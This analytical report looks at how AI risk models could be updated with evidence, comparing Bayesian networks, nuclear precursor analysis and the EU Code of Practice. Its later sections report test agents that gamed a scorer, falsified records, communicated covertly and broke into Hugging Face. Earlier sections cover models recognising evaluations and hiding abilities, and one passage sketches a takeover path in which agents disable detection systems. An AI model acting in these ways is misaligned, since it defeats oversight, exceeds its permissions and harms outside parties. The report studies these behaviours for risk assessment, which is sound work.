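Jackson and colleagues would begin with experts' estimates, weighted by confidence as if they were imaginary observations, and revise them with field data. The beta distribution did this earlier for two outcomes. For a node with four states, the corresponding rule is

new probability = (weight × expert's probability + number of reports of that state) / (weight + total number of reports)

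In the following example, with invented states and numbers, ten companies report how AI has changed the volume of phishing they receive. The last three columns show the updated probabilities for different weights.

| Change in volume | Expert's estimate | Reports | Weight 5 | Weight 20 | Weight 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No increase | 40% | 1 | 20% | 30% | 37% |
| Up to double | 30% | 2 | 23% | 27% | 29% |
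| Two to ten times | 20% | 3 | 27% | 23% | 21% |
| More than ten times | 10% | 4 | 30% | 20% | 13% |

The same ten reports triple the probability of the most serious state if the expert's estimate has weight 5, but hardly change it if the weight is 100. An expert's own confidence is a poor guide to the right weight. Cooke's method, one of the elicitation procedures Jackson and colleagues mention, is a better basis for weighting experts because it scores them on questions whose answers are already known.

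The example also assumes that all ten reports belong to the same row of the node's table. If the companies had different detection systems and their attackers had access to different AI tools, the reports might be spread over the nine rows, about one in each. At weight 20, a single report of a more than tenfold increase would raise the probability of that state from 10 to only 14 percent.

Adding up the weights of several experts can exaggerate how much they know. Five experts with a weight of 20 each would have a combined weight of 100, even if they had all read the same industry reports. Jackson and colleagues warn that such reports may overstate threats like phishing to drive demand for security products. They recommend combining diverse sources, which will help only if the sources don't share a bias.

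### Learning from incomplete data

A company may know which phishing emails its employees opened but not which ones an AI wrote. Jackson and colleagues suggest updating the network with field data using expectation maximisation, an algorithm that can handle such gaps. It first uses the network's current probabilities to estimate how many observed cases belong to each hidden state. It then recalculates the probabilities from those estimated counts, and repeats both steps until the probabilities stop changing.

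Suppose the network's starting values are that AI writes 40 percent of phishing emails, and that employees open 30 percent of these and 10 percent of the rest. Employees would then open 18 out of 100 emails, 12 of them written by AI, but suppose they actually open 36. Since AI wrote two thirds of the opened emails under the starting values, the algorithm attributes 24 of the 36 to AI. It also attributes 22 of the 64 unopened emails to AI. The updated values are that AI writes 46 percent of the emails, and that employees open 52 percent of these and 22 percent of the rest. These values match the 36 opened emails, so the algorithm stops.

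Many other numbers would fit equally well. AI might still write 40 percent of the emails, with employees opening 75 percent of them and 10 percent of the rest. The data show that employees open more phishing emails than expected, but they don't show how much of the increase is due to AI. The algorithm's answer to that question comes from the experts' starting numbers. To learn more, someone would have to find out who or what wrote at least some of the emails. (The basic algorithm also ignores the experts' weights after the start. Modellers can keep them by adding the imaginary observations to the estimated counts in every round.)

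### Reasoning from effects to causes

Jackson and colleagues also promise "diagnostic reasoning", which means conditioning on an outcome to learn about its causes. SaferAI's forward simulation can't do this. In the email example, learning that an employee opened a message raises the probability that AI wrote it from 40 to 67 percent. This updates the analyst's belief about that one email but not the general opening rates.

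Diagnosis is harder at the top of the network, because nobody can directly observe that a risk has become intolerable. An analyst could still hypothetically set the threshold node to "Intolerable" and see which causes become more probable. That might help a developer decide what to monitor, but the result would depend entirely on the network's existing probability tables.

Like MTAIR's map, the network could also help show where people disagree. A contributor to SaferAI's models stresses this benefit in the forum discussion *Quantitative AI risk assessment*.

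### Would the network have predicted later incidents?

Jackson and colleagues think it is not enough to check a network's fit to data or to ask experts whether they agree with it. They suggest that future researchers adapt seven validity tests by Pitchforth and Mengersen, and give examples of five.

| Type of validity | Question about the network |
|---|---|
| Nomological | Does its structure match established models of cyber attacks? |
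| Face | Do specialists agree that it seems to measure the right thing? |
| Content | Does it cover the whole threshold, or are important variables missing? |
| Concurrent | Do its results agree with other measures of risk, such as red-teaming exercises? |
| Predictive | Does it correctly predict new incidents from earlier data? |

For the fourth test, the modellers would need to hold back some evidence. Jackson and colleagues also want to use the results of red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, as inputs to the network. The network's outputs will tend to match results already used as inputs.

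The predictive test is the most demanding. Jackson and colleagues name two campaigns that Anthropic reported in 2025 as examples of incidents to predict: the GTG-1002 espionage campaign and an earlier one in which a criminal with limited technical skills used AI to extort 17 organisations within a month. They describe attackers breaking into networks, stealing credentials and exploiting vulnerabilities, but not phishing. A Bayesian network for phishing could not have predicted either campaign, so the test would need one that covers the other areas too.

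Anyone who builds that network now already knows about both campaigns, and could easily include nodes that make them look probable. A fairer test would fix the network first and record its probabilities for clearly defined future events. Even then, one incident would be weak evidence. If one network gave it a probability of 0.3 and another gave it 0.1, its occurrence would favour the first by only 3 to 1. The modellers would need many predictions, including predictions of incidents that never happened.

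Besides regular review of its structure, a network needs someone to supply new evidence consistently, as Jackson and colleagues warn. A neglected network would keep showing its last result, with no sign that it was out of date. Modellers could reduce this problem by giving old observations less weight. If they cut the weight by 20 percent every quarter, 30 observations would count as about 12 after a year, and new data would change the estimates more quickly. The network would also become less certain if no new data arrived, which seems right because attackers' methods change so fast.

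### An earlier framework that works with bands

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) suggested Bayesian networks for risk pathways that share steps, and left the tools for building and calibrating the networks to future work. Jackson and colleagues took up the idea nine months later, but those tools are still missing.

The earlier framework does have a usable spreadsheet. An assessor goes through a list of an AI system's capabilities, knowledge and means of acting, and describes how each could lead to harm. For each scenario, the assessor chooses one of six severity levels and one of nine likelihood levels, and the spreadsheet converts the pair into a risk level from 0 to 9. Wisakanto and colleagues use broad bands because they think exact probabilities for unprecedented events would suggest a precision that nobody has.

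The assessor decides how much each piece of evidence counts. In one example, testers get past a safety filter in 30 percent of attempts. The assessor considers how realistic the test was, records the result as partial evidence, and estimates how likely the filter is to fail in a real attack. Other people can check the reasoning in the written rationale, but without a likelihood they can't calculate the same estimate from the evidence.

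Broad bands can also hide the effect of new evidence. The highest likelihood level covers probabilities from about 9 to 50 percent (odds of 1:10 to 1:1), so an evaluation that raised a scenario's probability from 12 to 36 percent would leave its level unchanged. The summary also shows the highest risk level in each group of scenarios, so reassuring evidence about one scenario won't lower the result if another has the same level.

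Wisakanto and colleagues are more specific than Jackson and colleagues about who should update the assessment and when. They want organisations to name someone responsible for starting a new assessment and to define what triggers one, such as a major new version of the AI system, a newly discovered exploit, or a sudden jump in a key risk indicator. This is still re-elicitation, but a Bayesian network would need the same arrangements to get a steady supply of evidence.

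### How much can an evaluation show?

Both groups warn that evaluations cover only narrow sets of tasks and set only a lower bound on a system's ability. An AI system that writes a convincing phishing email in a test has shown that it can, but a failure may only mean that the testers used the wrong prompt or gave it too few tools. Wisakanto and colleagues think testers usually fail to bring out everything a system can do. The network's tables should therefore give successes more weight than failures.

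Phishing evaluations may also miss important kinds of attack. Jackson and colleagues describe a scam in which an employee gets a text that seems to come from the bank, then an email from the "CEO" that mentions the text, and then a phone call to "verify" the employee's identity. A test that scores single emails would not measure how convincing the combination is. They also want tests on social media, where people are used to casual messages from strangers, but developers tend to test the platforms they control.

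A further problem is that AI systems can often recognise evaluations. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave twelve language models transcripts from evaluations and from real use, and asked which was which. The probability that a model rated a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random real one was between 0.76 and 0.89, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Within each closed-source family, the newest model did best. Anthropic's models, for example, rose from 0.76 to 0.89.

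Li and colleagues measured only whether models recognise a test, and a model that recognises one may not behave differently. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises two findings that make the problem look less serious. Knecht and colleagues found that reasoning models' behaviour changes little when they say they are being tested. Nayan and colleagues found that the ability to recognise a test varies independently of the ability to act on that recognition. Even so, the same paper reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of one model because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

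A risk model needs an estimate of how often a system both recognises a test and changes its behaviour. In the worked example at the start, a test caught 10 percent of the dangerous systems that recognised it and hid their ability, and 90 percent of the rest. Suppose that 80 percent of dangerous systems recognise the test. If a tenth of these hide their ability, the test detects 84 percent of dangerous systems, and a negative result is 5.5 times as likely from a safe system as from a dangerous one. If six tenths hide it, the test detects only 52 percent and the ratio falls to 1.9. The systems would score the same on a benchmark of recognition in both cases, although a negative result is much less reassuring in the second.

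In a phishing network, this problem probably matters most for refusal rates, which Jackson and colleagues list among the evidence on defences against a growing volume of phishing. A system that recognised tests might refuse to write phishing emails for evaluators but agree more often for criminals. Tests could also make a system look more dangerous than it is, since Li and colleagues note that a system may behave badly in a simulation because it recognises that its actions have no consequences.

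### The five questions

The Berkeley network could take in evidence at almost any node, such as red-teaming results on AI systems or companies' records of how quickly they contain attacks. This is a wider range of evidence than SaferAI's two benchmarks provide.

The conditional probability tables would contain the likelihoods, but Jackson and colleagues have not published a set usable in a real evaluation. They have no standard method for turning test results into probabilities, so two teams following their proposal could fill in the same table very differently.

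Bayesian networks support conditioning, which Jackson and colleagues explicitly plan to use, so analysts could update their beliefs about the causes of harm after observing it. In the phishing example, however, the observable outcome is an opened email, and the network would need more nodes before anyone could enter a financial loss.

Jackson and colleagues expect people to revise the network's structure regularly. Their test of content validity could reveal missing variables, and failed predictions could show that something is wrong. The paper does not specify how poor the predictions must be before someone redraws the graph.

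The phishing network has no published estimate that new evidence could have changed, and no one seems to have released a completed version since January 2026.

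## How nuclear regulators feed incidents into risk models, and what AI would need

Nobody seems to have changed any of the AI risk models in the earlier sections because of a real incident. In nuclear power, such changes are routine. For more than forty years, analysts at the American regulator have taken faults reported by reactor operators and calculated how close each one came to damaging the reactor's core. Their methods come from a study that many experts at first distrusted.

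### From WASH-1400 to Three Mile Island

American regulators used to argue that physical barriers would contain the radioactivity from even the worst accident. In 1966 experts recognised that a melting core in a large reactor could break through those barriers. Regulators then had to argue that such accidents were very unlikely, and they needed probability estimates to support that argument.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the first systematic estimates of reactor accident risk in October 1975, in the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400). Its analysts started from an initiating event, such as a burst pipe, and drew an event tree that branches on whether each safety system works. The probability of a path through the tree is the product of the probabilities along it. Direct statistics were scarce. Paté-Cornell (2025) recalls in *Quantitative Risk Analysis* that the best experience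 for the first nuclear power plants came from the US Navy's submarine reactors.

The Lewis Committee, a review group, concluded in 1978 that the study's error bounds were much too narrow. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), the committee also wanted analysts to apply the study's methods to precursors, which are real events that could have led to an accident. In early 1979 the NRC rejected part of the study's findings.

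That March, the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. WASH-1400 had traced most of the risk to seemingly minor faults, and the accident began with such faults. Pumps stopped, a relief valve stuck open, and operators misread what was happening. The same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio eighteen months earlier, but the lesson never reached the operators at Three Mile Island. An official inquiry called for operating experience to be evaluated systematically across the industry, and the NRC set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme.

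### From an event report to a probability

Federal rules require the companies that run reactors to report many kinds of faults. They filed 165 reports in 2024, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025). An initial screening removed 141, and analysts studied the other 24.

For each event that needs a detailed analysis, an analyst adapts the NRC's computer model of that plant. If the reactor shut down unexpectedly or lost its power supply, the analyst sets the probability of that initiating event to 1 and calculates how likely core damage was to follow. The analyst marks the systems that failed as failed, but keeps the ordinary failure probabilities for systems that worked. This conditions the model on only part of what happened, because conditioning on everything, including the core's survival, would give a core damage probability of zero.

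Other faults go unnoticed without shutting the reactor down. For these, the analyst calculates how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. In an invented example, a plant's probability of core damage is normally 0.00001 a year, but 0.00013 a year with a broken backup generator. If the generator was broken for a month, the fault added (0.00013 − 0.00001) / 12 = 0.00001 to the probability of core damage.

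An event generally counts as a precursor from one in a million upwards, and as a significant precursor from one in a thousand. The NRC reports significant precursors to Congress, and in 1999 the NRC had a goal of no more than one a year. Its list includes these events:

| Event | Calculated probability of core damage |
|---|---|
| Browns Ferry, 1975: an engineer checking for air leaks with a candle sets cables on fire | 0.4 |
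| Rancho Seco, 1978: instruments fail and a steam generator boils dry | 0.3 |
| Davis-Besse, 1977: a relief valve sticks open | 0.001 |
| Davis-Besse, 2002: inspections reveal a damaged reactor vessel lid and other faults | 0.006 |

None of these events damaged a core, so a record of actual harm would treat them much alike.

### A storm at Duane Arnold

On 10 August 2020 a derecho, a fast-moving line of violent storms, hit the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa. Winds that may have reached 130 miles an hour damaged all six of its outside power sources. The reactor shut down automatically, and two diesel generators supplied the safety systems. Debris then clogged a strainer in the cooling water for one generator, and operators bypassed the strainer. Outside power returned after about 25 hours.

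The NRC's *Final ASP Analysis* (2021) puts the probability of core damage at 0.0008. About 35 percent of this comes from one scenario, in which both generators fail, both systems for pumping water into the reactor at high pressure fail, and operators cannot restore power within half an hour. The probability would have been about ten times higher without the plant's portable emergency equipment.

The existing plant model did not fit the event, so the analyst made at least eleven changes. Updating the model for this one storm involved conditioning on the event, setting new parameters and revising the model's structure. The model had no way for operators to bypass a clogged strainer, so the analyst added one with a failure probability of 0.001. Debris can also block two strainers at once, and the analyst set the share of blockages that affect both at 12.6 percent. The portable equipment had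 little operating history, so the analyst tripled the failure rates borrowed from permanent equipment. The analyst also dropped the model's assumption that core damage occurs if power stays off for more than 72 hours, because it lacked a clear basis.

The preliminary figure had been 0.001, according to the NRC's *Public Meeting on Risk Insights Associated with DAEC Derecho*, which was high enough to make the storm a significant precursor. The final figure, 0.0008, was too low. Both figures describe the same storm, so modelling choices decided how the NRC classified it. But the NRC published each of those choices, so anyone who disagrees with the 72-hour change can see what it was. The NRC noted that the storm was still the first precursor above 0.0001 since 2012, and it sent the main conclusions to other plants (NRC, 2021).

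### Updating the rate of an event

A plant model also needs rates, such as how often a plant loses outside power. If events happen independently at a constant yearly rate λ, the number of events in t years follows the Poisson distribution, which appeared earlier for reported cyber attacks. A convenient prior for λ is the gamma distribution, whose density is proportional to λᵃ⁻¹e^(−bλ) and whose mean is a / b. The likelihood of k events in t years is proportional to λᵏe^(−λt), so the update is as simple as it was for the beta distribution:

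Gamma(a, b) becomes Gamma(a + k, b + t), with mean (a + k) / (b + t)

The shape a works like a number of earlier events, and b like the years of exposure in which they happened. If a is 1 and b is 50, the prior mean is 1 / 50, or 0.02 events a year. One event in 10 further years would raise the mean to 2 / 60, or 0.033. Ten years without an event would lower it to 1 / 60, or 0.017.

The estimate depends on exposure as well as the number of events. If the ten years of records cover 100 similar reactors, the exposure is 1,000 reactor-years, and the same event lowers the mean to 2 / 1,050, or 0.0019. An analyst who does not know how many reactors were running cannot tell whether one event should raise or lower the estimate.

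Core damage is too rare to count in this way, but analysts can use precursors to estimate its rate, even from a year without core damage. Suppose that in one year, 100 reactors have between them one event with a core damage probability of 0.0008 and twenty with a probability of 0.00001 each. The probabilities add up to 0.001, or 0.00001 per reactor-year, which is a tenth of the NRC's benchmark of 0.0001. This is only a rough check, since the probabilities come from the same plant models that an analyst would want to test.

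### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in a test of hacking ability and had meant to isolate them from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of them had communicated through an unauthorised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research.

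The agents were mostly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. The test's developers estimated that 30 to 40 percent of the tasks could not be solved in the intended way. The agents identified the attack as outside their assignment but joined anyway. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained falsified records, though these were small trials. The agents' stated aim was to fool the scorer rather than people. About 95 percent of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model whose cyber safeguards OpenAI had switched off for the test.

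This incident had precursors too. Agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May. In late June some gained administrator rights over an internal system, and in early July their activity caused an outage. OpenAI paused some tests, fixed the flaw it had found and restarted on 7 July. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warning signs. After the outage, an analyst with something like the NRC's plant models could have asked how likely the next test was to reach an outside company.

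### Which premises does it bear on?

In Carlsmith's argument, the incident bears most directly on premise 1, that developers can build capable systems that plan and are strategically aware. The agents planned over several days and divided up the work. An analyst who thinks this settles premise 1 can raise the probability of catastrophe from 5.1 to 7.9 percent, as shown in the earlier table.

The incident doesn't make premise 4 true, because that premise requires deployed systems and around a trillion dollars of damage. But it counts as a warning shot, so it could lower the probabilities of the later premises if developers respond well. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* reports that OpenAI itself used the phrase "warning shot" and called for better safeguards.

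Premise 3, on the difficulty of building systems that do not seek power in unintended ways, is the hardest to judge. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the conduct to persistence and reward hacking, which means getting a high score in ways the designers did not intend. In July, before investigators had found the falsified records, the AI risk researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh saw no sign of scheming (Fortune, 2026). But Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* calls the attack a textbook example of an AI pursuing task success in unintended ways, much as older theories of misalignment predicted.

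These accounts agree on most of the facts, and calling the conduct reward hacking does not count against premise 3. The important question is whether developers can remove the tendency without giving up too much. OpenAI acknowledges that persistence is valuable but can amplify misalignment, which suggests that the same trait makes agents both useful and harder to control.

### How probable was the incident?

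To update premise 3, an analyst needs the probability of such an incident if the premise is true and if it is false. The next table starts from Carlsmith's estimates of 40 percent for the premise and 5.1 percent for catastrophe, and keeps his probabilities for the other premises unchanged. All the likelihoods are invented.

| The analyst's view | Probability of the incident if premise 3 is true | If it is false | Premise 3 afterwards | Catastrophe afterwards |
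|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks and weak isolation would have caused it either way | 0.6 | 0.5 | 44% | 5.7% |
| Hard alignment makes it much more likely | 0.6 | 0.2 | 67% | 8.6% |
| Easy alignment would nearly have ruled it out | 0.6 | 0.06 | 87% | 11.2% |
| Truly dangerous systems would have hidden it | 0.3 | 0.5 | 29% | 3.7% |

The same incident can therefore double the estimated risk or lower it by more than a quarter. The third view seems too strong. OpenAI gave a very persistent model many impossible tasks and a way to reach other agents, so some kind of trouble was likely even if alignment is fairly easy. The fourth view holds only if the agents were able to hide from people and wanted to, and the transcripts show little sign that they wanted to. A likelihood ratio between one and three seems easiest to defend, but nobody recorded an estimate before July, and it is hard to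 judge afterwards how surprising an event should have been.

In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) lists five things she was wrong about when the investigation began, including the scale of the attack and the agents' willingness to risk their own tasks for the group. She writes that, compared with the reward hacking known six months earlier, the incident feels more than halfway to a full AI takeover.

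This resembles the question NRC analysts answer about how close an event came to disaster. But "halfway" isn't a probability, and Cotra has no equivalent of a plant model. She does describe a path in which agents set up a hidden deployment inside an AI company, disable the systems meant to find it, bring in newer models, and take on so much of the work that they control the company. If each of these four steps has probability 0.1 given the one before, the path has probability 0.0001. If each has probability 0.5, the path has probability 0.0625, which is 625 times higher. By comparison, the revision that included the choice about 72 hours without power at Duane Arnold changed the answer by a fifth.

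### What counts as exposure?

The gamma calculation needs a number of events and an amount of exposure, and both are unclear here. Suppose an analyst starts with a shape of 1 and an exposure of 10 developer-years, which gives a mean of 0.1 events per developer-year. One break-in among five leading developers in a year raises the mean to 2 / 15, or 0.13. ITPro reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their own systems had gone rogue only after OpenAI's incident became public. If both cases count as the same kind of event, these two disclosures double the mean to 4 / 15, or 0.27.

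An analyst could instead count agents. If OpenAI launched 30,000 of them, one break-in gives a rate of about 1 in 30,000. The break-in counts as one event even though 700 agents took part, because they shared discoveries and recruited one another. Counting each participant as a separate event would wrongly raise the rate to about 1 in 43. Nuclear analysts face the same problem on a smaller scale when debris blocks two strainers at once.

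The unit also changes the forecast. If developers launch ten times as many agents next year under the same conditions, a rate per agent predicts ten times as many break-ins, while a rate per developer-year predicts no change. Perhaps the denominator should include only agents with impossible tasks and no safeguards. Wijk and colleagues disclose that OpenAI withheld some of the quantities as confidential, so outsiders cannot test these alternatives properly.

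### What AI lacks

Nuclear plants change slowly, so analysts studying Duane Arnold could draw on decades of experience with similar equipment. The plant was already on the list of significant precursors in 1977, when six relief valves failed to open properly in a test. By contrast, OpenAI deactivated the research model behind most of the July attack, and later models will differ from it. Older AI systems can still provide some evidence about newer ones, as submarine reactors did for power plants, but someone has to judge how much weight to give it.

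Reporting is also much less complete for AI. Reactor operators must report faults whether or not anyone outside would have noticed them. In the AI case, OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could remove confidential material from the report, and the investigators had to agree their questions with the company. Wijk and colleagues say worries about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their judgement calls, though they stand by their conclusions.

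The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards was outside the scope of the investigation. A precursor analysis would need this information most, because its result depends on how likely each remaining barrier was to fail. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks such investigations should establish, among other things, which safeguards were active, whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, and whether the agents would have behaved worse under other circumstances. The answers would fill in much of an event tree, but developers and regulators would first have to agree on one.

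### What the MIT tracker can supply

Several public databases collect reports of AI incidents. MIT's AI Incident Tracker takes reports from one of them, the AI Incident Database, and uses a language model to classify each by type, cause and severity. A modeller can use these records to see which kinds of harm have happened and notice any pathway missing from a graph.

The severity ratings are less reliable. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study in which two experts independently rated ten incidents. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Incomplete reports were probably one reason for the low agreement. With revised instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the experts' joint verdict at least as well as the experts had agreed with each other, but language models cannot recover details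 that the reports leave out.

Severity ratings of this kind are also based on the harm that occurred, so the Browns Ferry fire counts as an expensive accident at a power station. An analyst would have to know what else could have failed to rate it as a near-disaster.

The records also lack data on exposure, meaning how much people use AI. If reports of some harm doubled in a year when AI use tripled, the tracker would show a steep rise, even though reports relative to use had fallen by a third. If journalists had also become twice as likely to report each case, the actual number of cases would not have changed. Analysts could estimate rates from a database if developers supplied usage figures with their reports and also reported failures that harmed nobody.

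### Do nuclear methods transfer?

The reader who questioned SaferAI's cyber models on LessWrong also doubted the comparison with nuclear power. The reader argued that a model can greatly improve risk estimates for a nuclear plant because engineers know how the parts fit together. In the reader's view, the main uncertainty in cyber attacks and loss of control is how people and AI systems will react, and multiplying many small estimates does little to reduce it. The Hugging Face incident strengthens this objection because, unlike the valves in a nuclear plant, hundreds of agents spent days looking for a way around the safety system.

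SaferAI agreed about loss of control, for which it is pursuing a more qualitative approach, but was less sure about cyber attacks, where analysts can at least describe plausible routes to harm. It also argued more broadly that early nuclear estimates were poor too. One adviser to WASH-1400 wondered whether anyone should dare to attempt such a study before knowing how. But WASH-1400 made its assumptions explicit, so critics could challenge particular numbers, and it drew attention to the minor faults that later contributed to the accident at Three Mile Island.

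The nuclear history SaferAI describes is a good reason to publish rough AI risk models, but a weaker reason to expect them to improve. Nuclear estimates got better with the help of compulsory incident reports and decades of operation at similar plants. SaferAI has not yet tested its cyber models against real incidents. AI developers could adopt incident reporting and near-miss analysis now, even while the probabilities remain very uncertain.

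### The five questions

In the NRC's programme, analysts take evidence from event reports and enter each event at the nodes for the initiating event and the failed equipment.

Analysts use the Poisson distribution as the likelihood when they update rates. They don't need a separate likelihood to enter an observed failure, because they set the node for that failure to its known state. The Hugging Face incident is harder to use because no one can observe premise 3 directly.

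The event trees run from causes to effects, so a precursor's result does not by itself revise the probabilities of its causes. Analysts revise those probabilities by counting failures and updating the rates.

The structure of the plant models changes often, and improving them is one of the programme's official objectives. The NRC added earthquakes to all of them by the end of 2017 and high winds in 2020. Even after decades of incident analysis, the models are incomplete. Most still leave out fires or floods that start inside the plant, even though the Browns Ferry fire is among the worst events on the list.

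The programme publishes a probability for every precursor, so new evidence has changed its output many times. There are vivid accounts of the Hugging Face incident, and at least one investigator changed her mind, but nobody seems to have published a revised estimate from any of the AI risk models in the earlier sections.

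## Updating duties in the EU Code of Practice and developers' risk reports

American reactor operators must report faults by law, and the NRC uses their reports to publish new probabilities. In the European Union, developers of the most advanced AI have similar duties to report serious incidents and keep their risk assessments current, but they may do both in words rather than numbers. The safety and security chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out these duties. Anthropic's risk reports from 2026 show how an assessment changes when a developer revises it in prose.

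### Who has to follow the Code

The Code is a voluntary way of complying with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", roughly those that match the most advanced models and could do large-scale harm. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations carries this risk. The chapter's chairs expected about 5 to 15 companies to fall under these rules, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They warned that hundreds of models might pass the computing threshold within a few years.

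Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the Code in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined to sign. The Act also binds companies that don't sign, but they have to show in some other way that they comply. ALLAI's *GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) notes that the Act's duties for all these companies began on 2 August 2025. The Act let the European Commission fine them only from 2 August 2026.

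### What developers must estimate

Signatories write scenarios in which an AI model causes serious harm (Measure 2.2). They must consider at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation. They also gather general evidence, for instance from incident databases and expert panels (3.1), and test the AI model (3.2).

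Measure 3.3 covers risk modelling, which the Code defines as a structured process for specifying the pathways by which a risk might materialise. Signatories must build on their scenarios, take the evidence into account, and use methods that are at least "state of the art". The chapter does not prescribe Bayesian networks, simulations or any other formalism, although CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers it the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their AI.

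Under Measure 3.4, signatories must estimate the probability and severity of harm, but they may do so in words or numbers. One of the Code's own examples is a matrix entry that reads "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high". Another uses ranges of percentages and euros.

Developers must also define measurable risk tiers (4.1) and estimate when they will pass the highest tier they have reached so far (1.1). A range of dates is enough, though they may give a probability distribution. Developers define the tiers mainly by what an AI model can do, so a measurable tier doesn't provide an estimate of harm.

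### When the assessment has to change

Before releasing an AI model, a signatory sends the Commission's AI Office a Model Report that explains why it considers the risks acceptable. The signatory must also list the foreseeable conditions under which this explanation would no longer hold (7.2). If it later has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the explanation, it has to update the report (7.6). The Code's examples include one of the listed conditions occurring, a material change in the AI model's abilities or use, and developments that cast doubt on earlier tests. Serious incidents and near misses also count, including those involving a similar AI model from another company.

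Signatories look for such evidence after release through methods like user feedback, bug bounties and searches of known malware (3.5). They normally also have to give independent evaluators free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards.

| Event | Duty | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Report within 2 days | 9.3 |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | Report within 5 days | 9.3 |
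| Death | Report within 10 days | 9.3 |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or certain breaches of fundamental rights | Report within 15 days | 9.3 |
| Incident still unresolved | New report at least every four weeks | 9.3 |
| Incident resolved | Final report within 60 days | 9.3 |
| Grounds to doubt that the risks are acceptable | Update the Model Report within a "reasonable" time | 7.6 |
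| Deliberate change to the AI model that requires an update | Update the Model Report before releasing the change | 7.6 |
| Six months since the last report, for the company's most capable AI models | Update the Model Report, with some exceptions | 7.6 |
| Twelve months after release, or earlier doubts | Reassess the company's whole safety framework | 1.3 |

The deadlines for reporting incidents start when the company learns that its AI model was involved. An attack like the one on Hugging Face would probably count as a serious cybersecurity breach, so a signatory would have five days to report it but might take months to revise its risk estimate.

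The incident reports could supply some of the data that nuclear analysts have and AI analysts lack. They must describe the chain of events, the root cause and any safeguards that failed, along with relevant patterns in near misses (9.2). However, a near miss on its own has no reporting deadline. The Code also doesn't require the reports to state how much people used the model, so they would still lack data on exposure.

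### Would a scenario revised by hand comply?

Suppose a signatory's report includes a scenario in which AI agents attack another company without instructions, and rates it "unlikely" with "high" impact. After the Hugging Face attack, the signatory redoes its assessment. It adds that agents may recruit one another, describes new safeguards, and leaves the rating at "unlikely". It explains the revision in a changelog, as Measure 7.6 requires. The update would probably comply with the Code, even though the signatory never stated how probable such an attack would have been if its old rating was right.

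The main doubt is about the phrase "state of the art", which the Code defines as the forefront of research and practice, beyond what is already accepted as best practice. SaferAI's quantified cyber models arguably meet that definition, so the AI Office could ask a company why it modelled cyber attacks only in prose. Prose is easier to defend for loss of control, where SaferAI prefers a more qualitative approach. Companies must keep a justification for the methods they rely on (10.1), but the Code doesn't specify how strong that justification must be.

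### Should the Code require numbers?

The numerical models are not ready to be compulsory, and SaferAI calls its own results illustrative. If a company had to calculate the probability of losing control of its AI, it would produce a figure that readers might trust more than they should. The company would also choose the inputs, and could pick ones that give a reassuring result.

A compulsory method could also become outdated before the rules changed. The chairs suggested reviewing the chapter about every two years, and Cybench stopped being informative in much less time. Samwald and colleagues leave room for companies to find better methods and want regulators to recognise those methods.

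A verbal rating, such as a broad likelihood band, can stay the same even after strong new evidence. Verbal ratings are also hard to check against events. The Code requires a safety margin that takes into account the accuracy of similar past assessments (4.1), but nobody can measure the accuracy of "unlikely" without first deciding what it means.

Suppose a company calls ten independent scenarios unlikely and three of them happen. If "unlikely" meant 2 percent, the probability of three or more happening would be below one in a thousand, so the result would be strong evidence against the company's method. If it meant 30 percent, three would be the expected number.

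The case for numbers is strongest for recording how a company plans to update its risk estimates. The Code could leave the method open but require companies to state how much each condition they list under Measure 7.2 would change their estimate. A company might write that an unprompted attack by its agents would double its estimate of the risk of losing control. It wouldn't need a complete risk model to do this, and the AI Office could later check whether the company had followed its plan.

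### Anthropic's assessment of automated research

Anthropic publishes risk reports under its own safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy. These are separate from the Code's Model Reports, though they may serve some regulatory purposes. One risk they cover is that AI could automate research and development (R&D) and speed up progress dangerously. Anthropic changed its stated assessment of this risk several times in 2026.

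| Date and organisation | Evidence | Inference | Assessment or decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| February, Anthropic | Tests of Claude Opus 4.6 and a staff survey | The system is far from automating R&D in key fields | Risk "very low" |
| May, METR | Later tests and a lack of public reports of such automation | Anthropic's rating is right, but its evidence was inadequate | Agrees with the rating and recommends better surveys |
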